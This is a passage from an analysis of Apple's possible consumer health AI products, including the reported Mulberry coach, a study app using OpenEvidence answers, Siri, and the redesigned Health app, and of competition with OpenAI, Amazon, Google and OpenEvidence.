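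The readiness score shows that Apple is willing to release a feature that has no single test. But a misleading score might lead someone to skip a run, which is less serious than not calling an ambulance because of misleading advice about chest pain.

### The reported AI health coach

Apple never announced an AI health coach, and most of what is known about it comes from Bloomberg reports that relied on unnamed sources. In *Apple is working on an AI health coach*, Gurman (2023) described a coach that would also track users' emotions. By March 2025, Apple planned to include a coach in a new version of the Health app, possibly in spring or summer 2026, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2025), which summarised another Bloomberg report. Doctors on Apple's staff were reportedly helping to train it.

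The project was reportedly code-named Mulberry, and some employees called the planned service "Health+". According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly scales back plans for AI-powered health coach*, which also drew on Bloomberg, Apple had built a studio in Oakland, California, to film health experts and wanted a well-known doctor as host. In August 2025, Gurman still expected a paid service in 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Health*.

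On 5 February 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple had wound down Mulberry in the preceding weeks. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Is Scaling Back Plans for AI-Based Health Coach Service* (2026) attributes this to people who asked not to be named because the decision wasn't public. They said Apple would instead add some of the planned features to the Health app one by one.

The decision came after Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, took over the health teams following Jeff Williams's retirement. Cue reportedly told colleagues that Apple needed to move faster in health and that he didn't think the planned coaching service was good enough to compete. If so, Apple dropped it for commercial reasons, and even a successful chatbot study wouldn't guarantee a product.

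The same Bloomberg report said Apple was developing a chatbot for questions about well-being. It would use an internal Apple search system called World Knowledge Answers. The study app gets its answers from OpenEvidence, so Apple may have changed its plans or be working on two chatbots.

### The new Health app and Siri

Apple announced a redesigned Health app in September 2026, and several of its features match the reports about Mulberry. Users will see videos from clinical experts, and the iPhone's camera will assess how they move. Apple Intelligence will offer personal suggestions, such as a better bedtime routine after several late nights. Apple hasn't linked these features to Mulberry, but the release looks like the piece-by-piece one that Bloomberg described.

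A person who gets new lab results will see a video that explains what their LDL cholesterol number means and how to improve it. Clinicians can check a recorded video before anyone watches it, which they can't do with a chatbot's answers because it writes a new one each time.

Apple promised the new app for late 2026. In September, it included the app in a test version of iOS 27.2 but told developers the app wouldn't be in the public release, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Beta Previews New Apple Intelligence Health App* (2026). The app returned in a test version of iOS 27.3 on 3 November, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Back Apple's Redesigned Health App* (2026).

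Bloomberg also reported in February that Siri would handle more advanced health questions in iOS 27. Apple now says Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, can hold a conversation and take open-ended questions. Apple could therefore offer health answers through Siri without building a new chatbot.

### Answers in the Health app or Siri

Apple's most ambitious option would be to add the study's question-and-answer feature to every compatible iPhone. It would have a good case for this if participants understood the answers, trusted correct ones more than wrong ones and acted on warnings. Apple would also need to find that HealthKit data made answers more relevant without weakening those warnings.

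Siri would be harder to get right than the Health app because, like ChatGPT, it takes questions on every subject. It would have to recognise that "my arm feels strange" could describe an emergency. It might also read its answer aloud, and a listener is unlikely to open a citation.

Apple would need more evidence about young people too. Siri AI is available from age 13, but the study excludes anyone under 21. Apple also sets daily limits on Siri AI and plans to charge for more use, so it would have to make sure the limit didn't cut off someone describing chest pain.

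The FDA is more likely to treat the feature as a medical device if it gives personal advice rather than general information. Apple could limit it to general information, rely on the FDA's policy of not enforcing some rules, or apply for authorisation. Apple has been through that process with its heart feature, but by September the FDA hadn't authorised any device that used generative AI.

### A tool for preparing for doctor's visits

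Apple could instead help people prepare for appointments. Sumbul Desai told ABC News that clear information can help people arrive "more prepared, informed, and confident", and wants AI to be "a bridge, not a barrier" to care. This outcome fits Apple's public statements better than the other three.

Apple would have reason to choose it if participants asked better questions at appointments but often misjudged how urgent their problems were. That result is plausible, because people in the Oxford trial often underestimated urgency with or without a chatbot, and Google found that a guided assistant made people feel better prepared than a plainer one did.

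The tool could put a patient's test results, diagnoses and family history on one page with a few suggested questions, and leave the decisions to the doctor. Apple would still have to learn whether doctors find these pages useful. Asking participants wouldn't be enough, since users and clinicians gave different ratings in Google's study. The tool would also need to recognise people who shouldn't wait for their appointment. Organising facts and suggesting questions would raise fewer regulatory issues than listing likely diagnoses.

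### A service from a partner

Apple could leave the medical answers to OpenEvidence permanently and design only what the user sees. It is taking a similar approach to blood tests. Users of the new Health app will be able to buy a panel of more than 50 measurements for $119, and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics will do the testing.

This option would look better if OpenEvidence's original answers were consistently accurate and most mistakes came from Apple's rewording, which Apple could fix itself. But the study can't show that OpenEvidence is the best supplier if every answer in the study comes from OpenEvidence. Apple would have to send the same questions to other systems, including its own, and have doctors compare the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

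The companies would also need a contract for a much larger service, covering the right to use journal articles in answers to the public, changes to OpenEvidence's models, and who pays if an answer hurts someone. Hiring a partner wouldn't settle whether the service is a medical device.

### No product

Apple could also decide not to release anything. The clearest reason would be that participants trusted wrong answers, ignored warnings or were seriously harmed because of the app. Apple might also decide against a release if most participants stopped using the app after a few weeks, concluding that they preferred the chatbot they already had.

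Apple could still use what it learned, for example to set rules for other companies' chatbots that read HealthKit data, such as requiring them to show emergency advice first. It would need to test whether such a rule works, because people could learn to ignore warnings that appear on every answer.

If Apple didn't release a product, it wouldn't need the FDA's permission, but it would have to close the app carefully. Some participants may have used it for a year, and they would need notice and a way to keep any answers they wanted to show a doctor. Apple would also have to publish the results, including the bad ones, for the findings to help "the industry". If its chatbot failed, though, Apple would have little commercial reason to tell competitors why.

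## Apple's competitive position

If Apple releases a health assistant, it will compete with companies that already have one. Apple makes the phone and watch that record people's heart rates and sleep, and it controls HealthKit. OpenAI's advantage is that hundreds of millions of people are already in the habit of asking ChatGPT health questions. Amazon has clinicians, a pharmacy and a checkout its customers already know.

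| Company | What it controls | How health questions could bring in money | What it has to get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone, Apple Watch, HealthKit | Device sales, a subscription, fees from a partner | Medical answers, clinicians |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and its users' habits | Subscriptions, advertising | Health data, clinicians |
| Amazon | One Medical, Amazon Pharmacy, its store | Visits, prescriptions, memberships, software for hospitals | Data from phones and watches |

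### How a health question can earn money

Amazon has the most direct route from health AI to revenue, because its free chat can lead to a $29 visit, a One Medical membership or a prescription. One Medical's Andrew Diamond, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website, expands free virtual care*, hoped the wider release would help people "discover what it's like to get care from One Medical". Amazon Pharmacy had over 60% more customers in the third quarter than a year earlier, PYMNTS reported, although some of that growth would have come without Health AI. The pharmacy delivers within three hours in more than 350 cities.

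Diamond also said that many people get what they need from the assistant without consulting a physician. Amazon doesn't sell those people a visit, so it has a financial reason to let Health AI recommend appointments more readily than it should. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT often suggested unnecessary appointments even though OpenAI doesn't sell them.

Amazon can also use what it learns from Health AI in products it sells to hospitals. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) describes Amazon Connect Health, whose AI agents answer patients' phone calls. They book appointments and take refill requests but don't give clinical advice. Amazon's engineers applied lessons from Health AI to the product, including fixed rules for when a human must take over. Amazon says the product saves about one minute per call at UC San Diego Health, where calls averaged four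 minutes. Amazon could therefore profit from its work on Health AI's safety even if few consumers paid for a visit.

OpenAI sells subscriptions, so a health feature can pay for itself if it keeps people subscribed. Someone who has connected records from three hospitals and corrected their list of medicines has a reason not to cancel. Advertising is harder to combine with health. OpenAI has promised not to target ads using connected data, but that promise doesn't cover a question about migraines typed by someone who has connected nothing, and drug companies would pay well to advertise beside that question.

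Apple makes most of its money from devices, so it could give health answers away to sell more iPhones and watches. It could also charge another company for the right to supply the answers. In 2022, Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in the Safari browser. Apple also earns money from ChatGPT, because it takes a commission on many subscriptions bought in iPhone apps. At its standard first-year rate of 30%, a $20 monthly plan would bring Apple $6 a month.

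Apple does not need to make money from health questions, so it is better able to wait for a slow study than a company that does. Its executives also have less to lose by cancelling a health product they have doubts about.

### How the companies depend on one another

ChatGPT can read Apple Health data and One Medical records, so Apple's watch and Amazon's clinics both help OpenAI give better answers. If a One Medical blood test shows low iron and an Apple Watch has recorded a month of poor sleep, ChatGPT can use both to answer a patient who asks why they are tired.

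Apple benefits from ChatGPT because an Apple Watch is more useful to an owner who can ask ChatGPT what its readings mean. Amazon may benefit too, because users may go to its One Medical clinics when ChatGPT recommends seeing a doctor.

Apple could restrict access to HealthKit data, since it writes the rules for apps that use HealthKit. For example, it could forbid apps to pass the data to general-purpose chatbots. Apple's own assistant would then have information about Apple Watch owners that ChatGPT lacked.

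ChatGPT might not lose much if Apple withheld data. For the invented patient with high LDL cholesterol, it would miss only that she had walked less this year, which she could type in. Garmin and Oura could also connect their devices to ChatGPT directly, so Apple would mostly be withholding data from its own watch. That could make the watch less attractive to ChatGPT users.

Blocking ChatGPT from HealthKit would also be awkward for Apple, which tells customers they control their health data, and it could cause legal trouble. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued Apple, accusing it of protecting an iPhone monopoly partly by limiting what rival smartwatches and apps could do. If Apple blocked ChatGPT while launching a competing assistant, the department could cite that as another example. Apple could more easily defend a rule requiring every chatbot with HealthKit access, including its own,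 to pass the same emergency tests.

Amazon has less freedom than Apple to withhold data, because federal rules bar health care providers, including its One Medical clinics, from unreasonably obstructing electronic access to patients' records. Those rules generally don't cover the sleep readings on someone's watch.

Apple relies on other companies too. OpenEvidence supplies the study's answers, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models, including those for Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini technology. If Apple answered health questions through Siri, it would probably be using a competitor's technology.

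### What waiting could cost Apple

Apple's study will end in November 2027 at the earliest. By then, ChatGPT's health feature will have been generally available in the United States for almost 16 months, and Amazon will have offered Health AI to non-members for 20 months.

Arielle Trzcinski, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fierce Healthcare that health AI is "a first-to-market race" that big technology companies are winning against traditional providers. Trzcinski thinks providers that delay will lose influence over patients' decisions because people use the tools that are available, even imperfect ones. Trzcinski was warning hospitals and clinics, but Apple also has no health assistant on general release.

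The failure of OpenAI's separate health space suggests that people will make little effort to change where they ask health questions. If they wouldn't move to another part of ChatGPT, many won't leave ChatGPT to open Apple's Health app. Siri might do better because people can speak to it without opening an app.

OpenAI also has more chances to find rare failures. Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in one in a million conversations. If all 200,000 participants in Apple's study had one conversation a week, about 10 of these mistakes would occur in a year. If ChatGPT failed at the same rate, its 300 million weekly health users would encounter at least 300 a week. OpenAI wouldn't notice all of them, and its privacy promises limit how it can use some conversations. But Apple might not discover some problems until after a full release, even if it also tested the app with simulated patients,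 as Amazon does.

The technology will also change while Apple studies it. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's models several times since July, and OpenEvidence unveiled three new models for clinicians in September, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). If Apple keeps the same system throughout the study, its findings will apply to an old one. If Apple upgrades the system, it will have to separate the new model's effects from those of everything else that changed.

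### What Apple could gain by waiting

People who use AI for health don't seem especially loyal to one assistant. In EMARKETER's January survey, the shares of them using ChatGPT and Gemini add up to 133%, so at least 33% of them used both. Someone who already uses two assistants might try another, although the survey doesn't show that anyone gave up ChatGPT.

In a Forrester survey, only 28% of consumers said they would trust a public AI tool for initial guidance on symptoms, and 26% would trust one from their own health care provider. This low trust leaves room for a more trusted competitor despite OpenAI's early start. But a familiar medical name gave providers no advantage in the survey, so Apple's name would have to inspire more trust than a hospital's does.

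Apple's reputation for privacy might help it compete. The company has advertised the iPhone on privacy for years, and most people who ask chatbots about health have at least some reservations about sharing personal data. But in 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that Siri had recorded private conversations, though it denied wrongdoing.

Apple also has a large user base, and said in January that people were using more than 2.5 billion of its devices. Only some of them can run Apple Intelligence, but Apple could add a health assistant to those with a software update. Many owners already have health data in HealthKit, so they would have little to set up. ChatGPT also runs on iPhones, but OpenAI can't build it into the Health app or make it the phone's default assistant.

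Waiting lets Apple learn from other companies' mistakes. It has seen OpenAI create a separate health space and then give it up, and it can read the lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice. In January 2025, Apple suspended its own AI summaries of news alerts after one falsely reported that a murder suspect had shot himself. The study app also rewrites other people's text, and a similar mistake about a drug dose could kill someone.

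Some doctors also see a need for research. John Brownstein of Harvard told ABC News that "accurate answers aren't always useful", and that confusing answers can give false reassurance or delay care. Robert Wachter, whom Apple quotes in its announcement, also calls for rigorous study of what works. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) names him as a notable OpenEvidence user.

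The delay would be worthwhile if Apple released an assistant that people understood much better than they understand ChatGPT. If it released one of similar quality a year or more late, most ChatGPT users would have little reason to switch, and Apple would have to rely on the iPhone's reach to attract everyone else.

### Microsoft, Anthropic and Google

Microsoft unveiled Copilot Health in March 2026. Like ChatGPT's health feature, it combines medical records with data from wearables.

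Anthropic designed Claude for Healthcare for providers and insurers. In January, it also announced that paying US consumers could connect Apple Health to Claude. By November, Technopolis News was naming both Anthropic and OpenAI as companies with health features in their chatbots.

Google may be Apple's most dangerous competitor in the long run because it already has most of what it needs to compete. It makes Android, Fitbit trackers, the Pixel Watch and Gemini, and it has run two large studies of people using health AI. In January, Battelle (2026) wrote in *Health Takes Center Stage, Open Evidence Acquired (Predictions 2026, #5 and #4)* that Google was expected to follow OpenAI quickly with a health product. In September, the booking service Zocdoc announced that people would be able to book its providers through Gemini.

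### What OpenEvidence gains from reaching consumers

OpenEvidence earns money by showing doctors drug companies' ads during the few seconds its software takes to search for evidence. By February, its annualized revenue had passed $100 million, according to MedCity News. At about 20 million clinical conversations a month, that is roughly 40 cents per conversation. Amazon would take in as much per conversation if one Health AI conversation in 70 led to a $29 visit, but it would have to pay the clinician.

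Investors expect OpenEvidence to grow much bigger. They valued it at $12 billion in January, about 120 times its annual revenue. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that its valuation had reached $15 billion by October and that two thirds of US doctors use the service. If the two-thirds figure is right, signing up every remaining doctor would increase its number of US doctors by only half.

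Michael Robinson of Craft Ventures, an investor in OpenEvidence, told MedCity News that OpenEvidence could expand to nurses, pharmacists, medical students and other countries. It could also help doctors with documentation and care coordination. He didn't mention patients, a far larger market. Apple's study lets OpenEvidence try that market without building a consumer app.

The study itself would earn OpenEvidence little from advertising, even if Apple allowed ads. If 200,000 participants each asked one question a week and each question earned 40 cents in advertising, the total would be about $4 million a year.

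OpenEvidence will also learn much less from these patients than it does from doctors, because the Apple study limits keeping their questions and using them to train AI. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told MedCity News that each clinical conversation helps the company understand how physicians reason. OpenEvidence would benefit mainly from the association with Apple and from any results Apple shares.

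OpenEvidence could become Apple's competitor. It develops its own models, and Bruce reported that one of them, Darwin, got the first perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. It also has agreements with leading journals and a strong reputation among doctors. OpenEvidence (2026) says that physicians in a Stanford-Harvard study chose it more often than all other AI chatbots combined. To serve patients directly, it would need to give plainer answers and attract consumers. It could ask them for HealthKit access, as ChatGPT does.

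OpenEvidence's ad-based business model would be harder to adapt for patients. A frightened patient asking about chest pain may not be able to judge an ad for a heart drug as a cardiologist can. US rules also require drug companies that advertise prescription medicines to the public to explain the main risks, which is difficult in an ad lasting a few seconds. A licence fee from Apple would avoid these problems, so OpenEvidence has good reason to remain a supplier for now.

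OpenEvidence could supply other companies too. Apple's announcement doesn't mention an exclusive agreement, and OpenEvidence already works with Anthropic to reach doctors in Africa and Asia (Landi, 2026, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*).

Battelle predicted that another company would buy OpenEvidence in 2026. At $15 billion, OpenEvidence would cost Apple five times what it paid in 2014 for the headphone maker Beats, long its largest acquisition. If Google or Anthropic bought OpenEvidence instead, Apple would have to rely on a competitor for its medical answers or find a new supplier, possibly in the middle of the study.
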